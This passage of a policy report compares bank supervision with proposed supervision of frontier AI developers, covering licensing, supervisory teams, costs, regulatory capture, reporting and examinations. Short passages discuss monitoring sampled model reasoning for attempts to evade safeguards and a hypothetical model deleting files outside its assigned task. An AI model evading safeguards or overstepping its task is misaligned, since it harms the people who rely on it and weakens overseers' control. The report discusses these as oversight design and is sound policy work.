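Access to the Federal Reserve's support can be valuable enough that firms accept supervision to get it. The investment banks Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had stayed outside Federal Reserve supervision for decades. On September 21, 2008, six days after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, both got permission to become bank holding companies, which put them under the Federal Reserve's supervision and gave them lasting access to its support.

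Until September 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised the five biggest investment banks, including Lehman Brothers, through a program they could join or leave as they liked. The commission's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the program that month, blaming its voluntary design. An AI law that relied on developers to volunteer could run into similar problems.

### Supervision without the bargain

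AI developers get none of these benefits, so they have nothing to lose by refusing supervision. Wills therefore proposes that the legislature prohibit certain activities, such as training a frontier model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. In extreme cases, the supervisor could revoke a developer's license.

This resembles American banking law, which makes it a crime to run a deposit-taking business without government authorization. But a licensed bank gets valuable support, while a licensed AI developer would get only permission to do what it can do today without asking. The developer would therefore have more reason to fight the law in court and less reason to cooperate afterwards. Wills's ban would also have the problems of compute thresholds, because a company that could build what it wanted below the threshold would never have to apply.

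After the 2008 crisis, Congress let a council of regulators place large nonbank financial companies under Federal Reserve supervision, even though they had not agreed to a bargain. The council chose four: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge threw out its designation, partly because the council had assumed the company was in distress without assessing how likely that was, contrary to its own guidance. GE Capital shrank until the council released it. By October 2018, all four designations were gone.

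This precedent shows that a legislature can impose supervision without offering anything in return, and that officials who select companies one at a time under broad criteria may not be able to defend their choices. Writing the tests into an AI statute would be safer, but then only the legislature could update them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses two recent changes in American law that make the choice harder. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and they want clear authorization from Congress before an agency settles a question of major economic importance. The best compromise is probably a statute that sets a starting threshold and expressly lets the supervisor change it within limits.

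A government could also create a benefit for developers that accept supervision. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models if they choose to be certified by government-authorized private bodies. The more a developer feared being sued, the more reason it would have to seek certification. But people harmed by such misuse would lose a claim against a certified developer, and a careless developer could decline certification, as it could under California's voluntary scheme for verifiers.

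### Developers that move abroad or release their weights

Banks sometimes move to get better treatment. Nordea, the largest Nordic bank, moved its headquarters from Sweden to Finland in 2018 after the Swedish government planned to raise the fees banks paid into a rescue fund. The move put Nordea under the ECB, which applies much the same Basel standards as Sweden's supervisor. AI developers have no international standard of this kind, so a developer that moved might end up with no supervisor.

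How far a developer can avoid supervision by moving abroad depends on what the law prohibits. Suppose an American company trains its next model at a data center in the Persian Gulf, through a company registered there, and sells access to American customers. A ban on selling an unsupervised company's models in the United States would apply to it, but a ban on training them in the United States would not. The EU's AI Act already works somewhat like a sales ban, since it applies to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are based. But a sales ban would not affect a developer that kept its best model abroad for its own research.

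Open-weight models are harder to supervise. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and revoking the developer's license does not remove the copies. The supervisor's only chance to act is before release, when it can examine the model and delay publication if the developer is in its country and above the threshold. Stripping out the safeguards later takes very little compute, so the people who do it would not cross any threshold themselves. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as responsible for a new one only if the changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

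A foreign developer that gives its model away may not need American customers, licenses or banks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* considers offering open-weight developers free evaluations and certification to encourage them to take part. The offer might attract a company that wants businesses to trust its model. But it is a small reward compared with deposit insurance, and a developer that expected to fail the evaluation would have no reason to accept.

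## Supervisory teams assigned to a single firm

The Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated supervisory team to each of the eight banking groups in its program. The ECB's equivalent is a joint supervisory team, whose members come from the ECB and national authorities. Similar teams would give an AI supervisor staff who knew one developer well, but those staff would be in regular contact with a company that could offer them jobs at several times their pay.

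### The American teams

Each team has a lead and usually two deputies, according to the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025). The lead helps plan the year's work, oversees examinations, monitors the bank's condition and manages the staff, while the deputies direct team members day to day. The lead reports to a senior officer at the Reserve Bank for the district where the firm is headquartered (Boston, New York, Richmond or San Francisco). The team is the bank's main contact at the Federal Reserve, and it signs and sends the formal letters even when an examiner from outside the team led the work.

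A team lead normally moves on within five years. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Structure and Governance*, a web page last updated in 2023, set a five-year maximum and cited regulatory capture as a reason. By January 2024 the Federal Reserve had softened the limit to "generally" five years or less, and it gave examiners' independence and breadth of experience as the reasons for rotation.

No team contains every kind of specialist. Five programs work across all eight firms, covering capital, liquidity, governance and controls, plans for surviving or winding down after a crisis, and the monitoring of new risks. If there is a question about a bank's defenses against hackers, examiners from the governance and controls program can compare them with those they have seen at other banks, and the dedicated team can explain how the bank developed them.

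Several people have to agree before a criticism reaches a bank. If an examiner thinks the bank has tested its backup systems poorly, for example, the head of the examination drafts a letter. Managers from the relevant program vet the conclusion and pass it up to the program's heads if they disagree. A separate group, which normally includes someone from the program and someone from the dedicated team's leadership, then checks that the letter matches the managers' decision. An operating committee of senior officials from several Reserve Banks and the Board approves each year's work plan and considers the ratings the team proposes for its bank.

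These layers make it harder for one friendly examiner to protect a bank, but they take time. The Federal Reserve gives itself 60 days after an examination closes to send the letter. An AI developer could finish training a model and start using it internally in that time, so an AI supervisor would need a faster procedure for urgent findings.

In 2014 each dedicated team had 15 to 20 staff. Later figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, also count specialists. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) counted 682 Reserve Bank examiners who had worked in the program at some point between 2011 and July 2016. Of these, 198 had left, leaving 484, or between 30 and 40 for each firm then in the program. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had a similar ratio in March 2018, with about 720 examiners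 for 20 large banks, or 36 per bank, according to GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019).

The Federal Reserve has since begun to shrink and reorganize its supervision. In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, announced a plan to cut the Board's supervisory staff in Washington by about 30 percent. A year later, Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* that the Federal Reserve would regroup supervision into five regions under regional leaders.

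### The European teams

A coordinator at the ECB leads each joint supervisory team, and sub-coordinators from the national authorities direct their own countries' staff. BNP Paribas is based in France and owns large banks in Belgium and Italy, so officials from all three countries help supervise it. Coordinators serve for three to five years, and the ECB generally picks someone from outside the bank's home country, which reduces the temptation to protect a national champion.

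The national members still work for their national authorities, which control their pay and promotion. In 2016 the European Court of Auditors criticized the ECB for depending on those authorities for staff without enough control over the number and skills of the people they sent.

The team drafts decisions and sends them to the ECB's Supervisory Board, which consists of the chair, the vice-chair, the ECB's own representatives and the head of each participating country's supervisor. If the board approves a draft, it goes to the Governing Council, the ECB's top decision-making body, and takes effect unless the council objects within a period of at most ten working days. A coordinator who has become too sympathetic to a bank can still soften a draft, but cannot make the decision alone.

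An American AI supervisor could not choose a team leader from another country, but it could refuse to appoint anyone who had worked for the developer being supervised. It could in principle form a joint team with British or European officials, but the US government would have to let them see the secrets of companies it regards as strategic assets, which seems unlikely at present.

### What a standing team learns

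A visiting examiner can read a bank's current policy on risky loans, but one who has followed the bank for three years may also remember the previous policy, who wanted to change it, and whether the bank did what it promised the last time an examiner complained. The Federal Reserve expects its dedicated teams to connect problems found in separate examinations. For example, late liquidity reports and weak fraud checks might both come from an old computer system that managers keep putting off replacing.

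Suppose an AI developer tells its supervisor that a new model is too weak at biology to help anyone make a pathogen. A visiting team could check the test results and find nothing wrong. A standing team might notice that the company had allowed the previous model ten attempts at each question and this one only three. It might also know that the scientist who designed the test had resigned in the spring, and that the sales department had set a launch date before testing began. Any of these facts could have an innocent explanation, but a visiting team would not know to ask about them.

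Standing teams have a drawback even if nobody captures them, because people who study one company lose track of what is normal elsewhere. The Federal Reserve's manual suggests sending a single team to several banks when an activity is new or when supervisors know little about it. Both conditions would apply to most of what an AI supervisor examined. The supervisor would probably do better to start with small dedicated teams and a large pool of specialists who worked across all the developers, then enlarge the teams as it learned what to look for.

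### What six teams would cost

Suppose a government supervised six developers, with ten people dedicated to each and 120 specialists shared among them. That makes 180 staff, or 30 per developer, which is close to the ratio for large American banks. Suppose also that 60 of the 180 were researchers whom the developers would want to hire. The pay rates below are assumptions, not survey figures.

| Cost | Calculation | Annual total |
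|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 60 at $1 million | $60 million |
| Security engineers, lawyers, auditors and examiners | 120 at $300,000 | $36 million |
| Computing, secure offices and administration | Half of payroll | $48 million |
| Total | | $144 million |

An equal split would cost each developer $24 million a year. That is 2.4 percent of a $1 billion research and development budget, and a much smaller share of the biggest developers' budgets. If the researchers cost $3 million each and the other costs stayed the same, the total would rise to $264 million, or $44 million per company, which the industry could still afford.

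A government would find it harder to pay such salaries than to collect the money. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000. Congress lets the OCC set its own pay, and the regional Reserve Banks are not federal agencies, but neither pays examiners close to $1 million. A legislature would have to accept that a mid-level AI supervisor might earn more than the president. Wills suggests that governments can compete partly by offering public service and the chance to make important decisions. That will attract some people, though probably fewer when a developer's shares are rising fast.

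*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes getting around government pay limits with an industry-funded self-regulatory body that pays market wages. Developers would lend it research and safety staff for the committees that write its audit rules, and each member company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. The paper concedes that capture is a real concern but argues that every scheme faces it, including the present one, in which companies lobby out of public view. That is true, but a public agency with special pay rules could offer the same salaries without giving companies board seats.

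The ECB charges banks for their own supervision, and the total has recently been more than €600 million a year. It splits a tenth of the bill for the largest banks more or less equally and divides the rest according to each bank's assets and risk exposure. An AI supervisor could not charge by risk in this way and would have to use something like spending instead. A developer responsible for 40 percent of the group's spending would then pay about $54 million of the $144 million, and one responsible for 5 percent would pay about $9 million.

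The largest developer would then supply 38 percent of its supervisor's income. The Office of Thrift Supervision, an American agency funded by fees from savings institutions, got only 12 to 15 percent of its revenue from its biggest payer, Washington Mutual. After that bank failed in 2008, Senate investigators criticized how gently the agency had treated it, and Congress abolished the agency. Savings institutions could also switch to another regulator, which would then collect their fees. An AI law could remove much of this danger by fixing the supervisor's budget and making the other developers cover the shortfall if one left or shrank.

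Compulsory fees are also safer than letting companies choose whom to pay. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes plans for competing private verifiers because strict verifiers could lose customers. It argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudged a risk would lose its own money. A public supervisor would not have that financial incentive, but it also would not need to keep customers.

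### Capture through jobs

An examiner who hopes to work for a bank may avoid annoying it, even if nobody at the bank has mentioned a job. Of the 198 examiners who left the Federal Reserve's large-bank program during the period the GAO studied, at least 80 went to the financial industry, including law and consulting firms that serve it. Of those 80, 37 joined firms that the program supervised. The Reserve Banks did not know where another 71 had gone, although some had probably retired.

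These figures don't show whether examiners did favors for their future employers before leaving. In a 2014 study, the economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi looked for signs of such favors. They used public CVs to track the job changes of tens of thousands of people who had worked for federal and state banking regulators, and compared these with the number of penalties that regulators were imposing in each state. More people left for banks when enforcement was heavy. If examiners were trading leniency for jobs, one might expect more of them to leave when enforcement was light.

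They suggest that strict and complicated regulation makes a regulator's knowledge more valuable, so banks pay more for it. If so, an ambitious examiner has a reason to be demanding, and perhaps to favor rules that only insiders understand. But because the study compares flows of people across states and years, it cannot show whether a particular examiner was lenient toward a future employer, and bank examinations are too secret for most outsiders to check.

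Patent offices publish their decisions, so favoritism by individual examiners is easier to detect. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. The effect may be weaker in bank supervision, because a bank examiner's conclusions pass through several reviewers while a patent examiner works largely alone, but it could still exist.

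Lucca and his colleagues also found that regulators lost more staff to the private sector in economic booms, and that highly educated employees stayed for shorter periods. An AI supervisor would be hiring highly educated people in the middle of a boom. Even if none of them favored a developer, many might leave just as they became useful.

### Capture through a shared outlook

Officials can also come to share the industry's outlook without expecting anything in return. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. In his account, regulators are more easily persuaded by people they consider members of their own group, by people of higher social or intellectual status, and by people they know personally. An official influenced in these ways need not be dishonest and will usually believe that the industry has the better argument.

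In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision before the financial crisis. According to the GAO, Beim later told Congress that the New York Fed suffered from a weak form of capture, in which staff deferred to the firms and did not strictly enforce requirements. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed dismissed in 2012, said that her superiors had pressed her to soften a criticism of Goldman Sachs, and she released secret recordings of meetings. The New York Fed denied that the dismissal was related to her findings, and the courts rejected her lawsuit.

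All three of Kwak's mechanisms would be strong in AI. A supervisor's researchers would often have studied or worked with people at the developers and admired their papers. Many would live near them in San Francisco. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence. Seven named cultural capture through status as one of its channels, and 15 named agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers work on.

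Some people at AI companies argue that their employer must stay ahead because its rivals are less careful. A supervisor who came to believe this about the company they supervised would hesitate to delay its next model, and would see that hesitation as concern for safety. Bank examiners have heard a similar argument from bankers, who warn that strict supervision will push lending to less regulated firms. Such arguments are hard to guard against because they are sometimes right.

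The two kinds of capture call for different safeguards. Banning officials from taking jobs with a developer removes a reason to be lenient, but it does not change what they believe. An official hired from outside the industry may be more skeptical of its beliefs and still want a job there.

### What the GAO found at the OCC

The GAO's 2019 study looks closely at how a bank supervisor protects itself against capture. The GAO interviewed 69 people who worked on large banks, read the papers from three examinations, and analyzed 3,622 decisions from 2011 to 2017 about whether employees' personal interests barred them from certain work. Three examinations are too few to represent the whole agency, and the GAO looked for weak safeguards rather than proof that banks had captured anyone.

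In two of the three examinations, examiners proposed formal criticisms, known as Matters Requiring Attention, that never appeared in the final letter to the bank. The papers did not show how the team decided to drop them. In one case they mentioned that the bank had started to address the problem and that another federal regulator planned to look at it. These may have been good reasons, but nobody reading the file could tell whether they were the team's actual reasons.

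Agency policy made this kind of checking harder, because it required teams to delete earlier drafts. One of the final letters was the ninth version, and the previous eight were gone. Teams also did not have to keep notes of their meetings with bankers, although 67 of the 69 staff said they spoke with bank officials regularly during examinations. Six of the 69 said some senior managers preferred to deal with complaints from banks themselves and might not tell the examiners. Some bankers had a personal reason to complain, because they earned bonuses for avoiding supervisory criticism.

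The study also found that 86 employees who left between 2015 and 2017 reported that they were going to a bank, a savings association or a holding company. Of these, 59 had heard about the job through personal connections or from the bank itself. When an examiner joins a bank they recently examined, a colleague is supposed to reread the examiner's work for signs of favoritism. The OCC completed 16 such reviews and noted a possible ethics violation in one. In three other cases, employees had worked on matters involving their new employer within the past year, but the OCC did no review.

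The OCC tracked its own risk of capture with only two indicators, the tone of its press coverage and whether examiners were rotating on schedule. It at first rejected five of the GAO's nine recommendations, arguing among other things that writing down internal discussions would leave less time for supervision, but later accepted several of them. According to the GAO, the agency has since carried out seven of the nine, and examiners must now explain in writing why a proposed criticism did not reach the bank. The OCC still does not track informal advice to banks, and as of October 2024 it had not finished adding conflict-of-interest data to its staffing process.

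### Whether the safeguards work in a small industry

Wills borrows safeguards from banking, including rotation, cooling-off periods, off-site work, overlapping agencies, outside review and a devil's advocate. Several of these are weaker for AI because a handful of companies employ most of the people who know how to build frontier models. Banking has many more employers, since the United States has thousands of banks and a former examiner can also work for insurers, consultants or accounting firms.

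Rotation works with six companies, or even with two, because an official who moves from one to another loses the attachment to the first, but it doesn't reduce attachment to the industry as a whole. Banking's five-year limit also looks too long for AI, since ChatGPT did not exist five years ago. A limit of two or three years would make more sense if the lead and the deputies moved at different times, so that someone on the team always knew the company's history. The rule would need to require a move to a different company. At the time of the GAO's study, an OCC team lead could spend ten years on a bank's loans and then ten more on the same bank's asset management.

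American law bars a senior bank examiner from working for a bank for one year after supervising it, but the examiner can join any other bank during that time. Wills suggests a ban of several years for AI. A ban that covers only one developer would let the official go straight to a competitor, but if it covers all developers, few researchers will take a job that keeps them out of their own field while their skills go out of date.

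The supervisor could pay departing staff during the ban. If a quarter of the 60 researchers left each year, giving each of them a year's full pay would cost $15 million, about a tenth of the budget in the table. A paid one-year ban on joining any frontier developer seems a reasonable compromise. It should also cover specialists who work across several companies. The GAO noted that the Federal Reserve's ban did not cover examiners who led reviews of many banks at once.

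Conflicts of interest also arise when people join the supervisor. The OCC keeps a new examiner away from a former employer for two years. If an AI supervisor did the same, a researcher hired from Anthropic could not supervise the company he or she knew best. The researcher might also own Anthropic shares that would gain value if the supervisor delayed an OpenAI model. New staff would therefore have to sell their shares in every developer, which can be difficult when a company is not publicly traded.

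Moving examiners out of the company's offices reduces daily contact regardless of how many other employers there are, although examiners could still meet the company's staff socially. The OCC tried it after foreign reviewers warned in 2013 that resident examiners might grow stale and too familiar with a bank's managers. It gave up in 2017, when its head called the move impractical. An AI supervisor could base its examiners elsewhere but should inspect model weights on the developer's own machines, because every extra copy could be stolen.

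Overlapping agencies suffer most from the shortage of experts. A company would have to capture several regulators instead of one, but three agencies that split 60 researchers would have 20 each, or about three per developer. The OCC's dropped criticism illustrates another danger, that each agency might leave a difficult problem to the others. One full supervisor and a small second body with the right to see its files would be more practical than several full supervisors. Foreign institutes could provide another check if developers gave them access to the same models.

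Outside review is more practical, because much of it does not require AI expertise. The GAO's auditors noticed that criticisms had disappeared without explanation, and they did not have to value a bank's derivatives to do so. They could find similar gaps at an AI supervisor if it kept its drafts, recorded its meetings with developers and noted who had objected to a decision. Judging whether a model was safe to release would be harder, and would require experts from the same small pool.

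A team needs only one person to act as devil's advocate and argue against its conclusion. But if everyone on the team used to work at the same three companies, that person may not think of the objections an outsider would raise. Colleagues also learn to discount someone whose job is to disagree. Recording real disagreement is probably more useful. The Federal Reserve requires its program heads to document important dissenting views when a steering committee cannot agree, and allows them to refer the dispute to the operating committee.

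Wills also recommends hiring people with different intellectual backgrounds, which would make the supervisor less dependent on the developers for staff. Much of the work does not require experience training a frontier model. A security engineer from a bank can check who has access to the weights, and a former nuclear inspector can check whether a company follows its own emergency procedures. In the six-company example, people like these fill 120 of the 180 posts. Researchers fill the other 60, and they would still be the hardest to replace and the most likely to get an offer from a developer, so the supervisor should avoid letting any of them decide alone whether a model is safe.

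## Continuous monitoring and regular meetings with the firm

Supervisors do much of their work outside formal examinations. In 2014, examinations and cross-firm reviews took up the equivalent of 55 full-time staff on the New York Fed's teams for the largest firms. Routine monitoring and miscellaneous duties took up 113, and in-depth monitoring projects on single issues took up another 21.

Monitoring is continuous in the sense that some information arrives every working day and the team can ask for more at any time. An AI supervisor could work the same way, but it would first have to decide what information to ask for.

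### What a bank sends

The largest banks file a detailed liquidity report with the Federal Reserve every business day. They list what they own and owe by product type and by the date the money is due, for the whole group and for each important subsidiary. The Federal Reserve's *FR 2052a Complex Institution Liquidity Monitoring Report* traces this design to the 2007–08 crisis, which showed that supervisors needed timely figures and that a single total for the group was not enough.

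With figures for each subsidiary, a supervisor can see a cash shortfall before payments are due, even if the group as a whole has enough cash. Suppose a group holds $60 billion in cash and must pay out $50 billion this week. Its London trading subsidiary owes $30 billion of that but holds only $5 billion. American law limits how much a bank can lend to its affiliates, so the group may not be able to cover the subsidiary's $25 billion shortfall.

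Some smaller groups, with at least $100 billion in assets, file the same report monthly. Silicon Valley Bank's parent company was one of them. The run on the bank lasted two days, so a monthly report was no help once the run had begun, and a daily one would mostly have recorded damage already done. The Federal Reserve can require monthly filers to report more often during periods of stress, but only after someone has noticed the stress.

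Supervisory teams also read the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that a bank produces for its own managers, because standard forms cover only what their designers thought to include. They can request any of these reports, and they often have direct access to the bank's internal systems. Board papers are especially useful because they show what the directors knew when they made a decision. For example, if losses in one business tripled in a month and the board saw only an annual total, the supervisor learns about the losses and also that the board lacked the detail to notice the increase.

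The teams also use the work of the bank's internal auditors, employees who check other departments. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) now instructs Federal Reserve staff to rely on internal audit's confirmation that a bank has fixed a problem, as long as the audit department is effective and its checking was satisfactory. Before an AI supervisor could safely do the same, it would have to find out whether a developer's auditors understood the models well enough to tell a real fix from one that merely passed the original test.

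Even a large team receives more than it can read closely, so it looks mainly for changes since the last report. This is a sensible way to find sudden problems, but the team may never notice a weakness that was there from the start or that grows slowly.

### Who meets whom

The head of a New York Fed supervisory team meets the chief executive and board members of the bank it supervises. The team's financial analysts meet the chief financial officer, and its business specialists meet the managers of the businesses they cover, such as credit cards or bond trading. Risk specialists talk to the internal auditors and the chief risk officer's staff.

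According to the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Monitoring and Analysis Program Operating Manual* (2025), staff plan a year of these meetings for each bank in a spreadsheet that lists how often each meeting should happen and who should attend. Staff can add meetings about a business that worries them or drop ones that have proved useless, and every quarter they check the plan against the meetings that took place.

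In an open-ended meeting, a supervisor may ask how a manager became comfortable with a decision and what analysis supported it. Supervisors often ask several people the same question, since conflicting answers can point to a problem. At an AI developer, a supervisor might ask both the head of research and the head of security who approved giving a new model access to the company's code. If each named the other, staff would probably not be following the approval process.

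Guynn and Williams give managers a reason to volunteer bad news that they would otherwise have reason to withhold. If a bank finds a serious deficiency itself and promptly starts to fix it in a reasonable way, supervisors will normally make a nonbinding observation instead of a formal finding. The same approach would suit AI, because developers will discover many problems that no supervisor would know to look for. But it could also reward a company for disclosing a problem just before an examination that would have exposed it anyway.

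A central monitoring group at the Federal Reserve reviews the notes from these meetings every week and summarizes developments across the banks in a monthly dashboard. It scans social media daily for emerging risks, and it coordinates the response when an event such as a war, a large default or a cyberattack could affect several banks at once. Once a year it surveys the main risks, and the program uses that survey to plan its next round of examinations.

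### Why monitoring does not lead directly to a finding

In the large-bank program, findings and ratings generally come from examinations, not from monitoring. This is stricter than the Federal Reserve's general definition of monitoring, under which the results could change a bank's rating. The Federal Reserve's reason is that monitoring is meant to show where more work is needed, not to assess the bank.

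The distinction makes sense because examiners set their questions in advance, test evidence and defend their conclusions to other supervisors, but nobody has yet checked an odd number in a daily report this way. If a bank's cash falls by $8 billion overnight, the cause might be poor controls, a client's scheduled payment or a typing error. The supervisor can call the bank's treasurer to ask. If the answer is unconvincing, the Federal Reserve can approve a quick examination by three to five people, with an email instead of the formal opening letter.

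The Federal Reserve also prefers to discuss monitoring separately from examinations and old findings, either in different meetings or in different parts of the agenda, so that monitoring gets enough attention. Managers probably also speak more freely when the conversation cannot lead directly to a formal criticism.

The rule slows supervisors somewhat. In 2014, the New York Fed's teams could take formal action based on an in-depth monitoring project once more senior staff had reviewed the results. The teams often preferred these projects to examinations because the projects were more flexible and could be quicker. An AI supervisor could keep the present rule for ordinary concerns but would need an exception for emergencies. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let senior officials immediately halt a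 developer's dangerous activities. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

### What an AI developer could report

An AI supervisor could start with six kinds of information. The intervals below are rough, and the supervisor would need to shorten them when something looked wrong.

| Information | How often | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | At set points in training, before internal use and before release | Find out whether a model has gained a dangerous ability |
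| Incident logs | Serious incidents within a day; the full log monthly | Find repeated failures and near misses |
| Records of internal deployment | At first use and whenever access widens; a full list monthly | Know which unreleased models are running, who uses them and what systems they can reach |
| Samples of model reasoning | Weekly | Look for attempts to get around instructions or safeguards |
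| Allocation of compute | Monthly | Notice unreported training runs and sudden growth in internal use |
| AI's share of AI research | Quarterly, with large changes within four business days | Judge how fast capabilities may advance and whether people still check the work |

The last row follows ARI, which adapted its deadlines from the reports that listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. ARI wants the filings to be based on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of compute used for autonomous AI work. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement.

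ARI would also make developers report what share of their AI's output people review. Suppose AI systems propose 100,000 changes to a company's code each day, and 200 reviewers can each read 40 of them properly, so people check 8 percent. If output doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, the share falls to 4 percent, though the company can truthfully say that humans review its AI's work.

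Samples of model reasoning need the most care. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act, and a supervisor can read these for signs of trouble. Suppose the idea of evading a safeguard appears in these steps in one session out of 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 sessions has only about a 10 percent chance of including one, and the supervisor would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95 percent chance. Software could search all the sessions and flag suspicious ones for a person to review, with a random sample as a check on the software. Neither method would work if the written steps left out what caused the model's behavior.

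### A model used inside the company for months before release

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, gives it to 2,000 employees in February and releases it to the public in June. Internal use on this scale is realistic, since Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described extensive use of its most capable models for the company's research and engineering, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

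Suppose a company starts using a model internally on February 1 and releases it in June. If the supervisor received evaluation results only at release, the model could by then have spent four months writing code for its successor, with access to some of the company's most valuable files. Quarterly reports would help only a little, because the model would first appear in the report for the quarter ending March 31, which might arrive weeks later. If the company had to notify the supervisor when it first used the model internally, the supervisor would learn about it at the beginning of February.

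The law would have to define first use. Engineers save and test many copies of a model during training, and a notice for every copy would make the important notices hard to find. The law could instead require a developer to notify the supervisor before anyone outside the training team uses the model, or before the model can act on the company's real systems. The second condition would also cover a training team that used the model for its own research.

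Some developers might still report late, by mistake or on purpose, and the compute figures offer a partial check. If the share of compute going to internal use rises from 10 to 25 percent in February and the developer has not reported a new model, the team can ask why. Employees may just be using an old model more, which the team could check by looking at access logs or asking a few researchers which model they used that week. A trial by fifty people might barely change the compute figures, though, and the supervisor would probably miss it unless someone mentioned it.

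Suppose the developer sends its evaluation results in January and reports the deployment in February, as required. In March, the incident log shows that the model deleted files outside its assigned task three times. Managers say that three incidents in a million sessions are too few to matter. The supervisory team would want to know how the company detects such incidents, because a company that checks 1 percent of its sessions and finds three may have had about 300.

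If the team is still worried, it can ask for a quick examination. Under the bank rule, the model would keep running in the meantime. A bank supervisor can often accept this delay, because a weak control may take months to cause a loss. An AI supervisor should be able to ask the developer to restrict the model's access while examiners work, and to order the restriction if the developer refuses and the danger is serious enough.

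### Why the reports cannot yet be compared

American banks follow common accounting standards, and the instructions for each regulatory report define what belongs on each line, so "90 days overdue" means the same thing at every bank. Supervisors can therefore compare two banks' daily liquidity reports and ask why one relies so much more on funding that could be withdrawn the next day. The banks' own management reports are less uniform, and supervisors use them mainly to follow one bank over time.

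AI developers have no common definition of AI's share of their research, so each can choose its own measure. One company might estimate that AI did 20 percent of all its research last month, while another might report that its agents completed 40 percent of the tasks researchers gave them.

The second company has not necessarily automated twice as much of its research. If it had 5,000 tasks that month and agents completed 400 of the 1,000 they were given, their success rate was 40 percent, but they did only 8 percent of the company's tasks.

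A success rate can also change because the mix of tasks changes, even if the agents stay the same. If agents succeed at 80 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones, a company that gave them equal numbers of both would report 50 percent overall. If nine-tenths of the tasks were easy, it would report 74 percent. A company that gave its agents harder tasks might therefore see its success rate fall while it automated more of its research.

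An estimate of AI's share of all research would depend on who judged the work. If a developer used its own models as judges, a new model might rate the same work differently from its predecessor. A supervisor would want people to rate a sample of the same projects to see how far they agreed with the models.

Even one company's measures can give very different impressions. Anthropic reported in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its newly merged production code, but according to Benzinga, the company did not think AI had yet doubled the speed of its research. Both can be true. If coding takes 30 percent of a researcher's time and AI cuts that coding time by four-fifths, the researcher works only about 1.3 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes another measure, Anthropic's test of Claude's choice of the next step at difficult points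 in real research. Claude matched human judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent the following April.

A supervisor could already use figures like these to track a single developer, provided the company kept its method the same or recalculated the old figures whenever the method changed. Comparing companies would require common definitions. Even a seemingly simple measure, ARI's share of compute, depends on whether work counts as autonomous when an agent stops every hour for a person's approval, and on how to add up time on different kinds of chips. The supervisor could settle such questions in the instructions for its reporting form, as bank regulators do, and would have to revise those instructions as research methods changed.

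## Examinations of one firm and of several firms at once

If supervisors doubt what a company has reported, they can send examiners to check. An examination covers set questions within fixed dates and can lead to formal findings that the company must act on. It is also slow. A full Federal Reserve examination can take five months from first planning to the letter giving the bank its results, and the examiners may spend only about a month of that questioning the bank.

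### One examination from start to finish

Suppose the Federal Reserve wants to examine whether a bank could restore its payment systems after a cyberattack. It generally starts preparing eight to twelve weeks before the examination. The examiner in charge drafts a scope memo that explains the reason for the examination, assigns questions to examiners and describes how they will choose what to test. Managers must vet the memo at least 50 days before the examination starts. The bank never sees it, presumably because a bank that knew which backups the examiners planned to test could make sure those worked.

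The bank gets an entry letter 37 days before the examination starts. The letter lists the dates, the scope, the examiners' names, and the documents and meetings they are requesting. The bank has about a month to send the documents, and the examiners read them in the final week before the start.

The core phase usually opens with a meeting between the examiners and the bank's managers. The examiners then interview staff and do transaction testing, which means checking individual cases to see whether the bank follows its policies. If staff are supposed to test every backup once a quarter, the examiners might pick twenty backups, ask for the latest test record for each, and watch the staff restore one. Near the end, the examiners discuss their concerns with the bank, which can correct mistakes of fact. Under the Federal Reserve's 2020 *LISCC Liquidity Program Operating Manual*, examiners may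 not say at this stage how serious they think a problem is, because senior Federal Reserve staff have not yet decided.

Each examiner drafts a conclusion memo within seven days of the end of the core phase. The examiner in charge can comment on each memo but cannot change its conclusions, and then combines the memos into one, with a draft due by day 21. A separate record tracks each proposed finding through every review, and a reviewer who disagrees with an earlier reviewer must explain why. In the OCC examinations that the GAO studied, criticisms disappeared without such an explanation.

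Managers vet the findings around day 35, and more senior staff may vet them again by day 45 if people disagree or the bank's rating might change. The letter must go out by day 60. For examinations that also include banks outside the program for the largest firms, the Federal Reserve's *Large Financial Institution (LFI) Supervision Operating Manual* (2022) allots the last 15 days to the letter. Reviewers have five days to edit it, the examiners have three to respond, and the reviewers have two more for a final check. The last five days are for signing and sending it.

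When examiners only need to check that a bank has fixed an old problem, one to three of them should finish the core phase within ten working days, or within four weeks if staff are short. A full examination covers more ground, so its core phase probably takes more than four weeks.

### Five months against ten weeks

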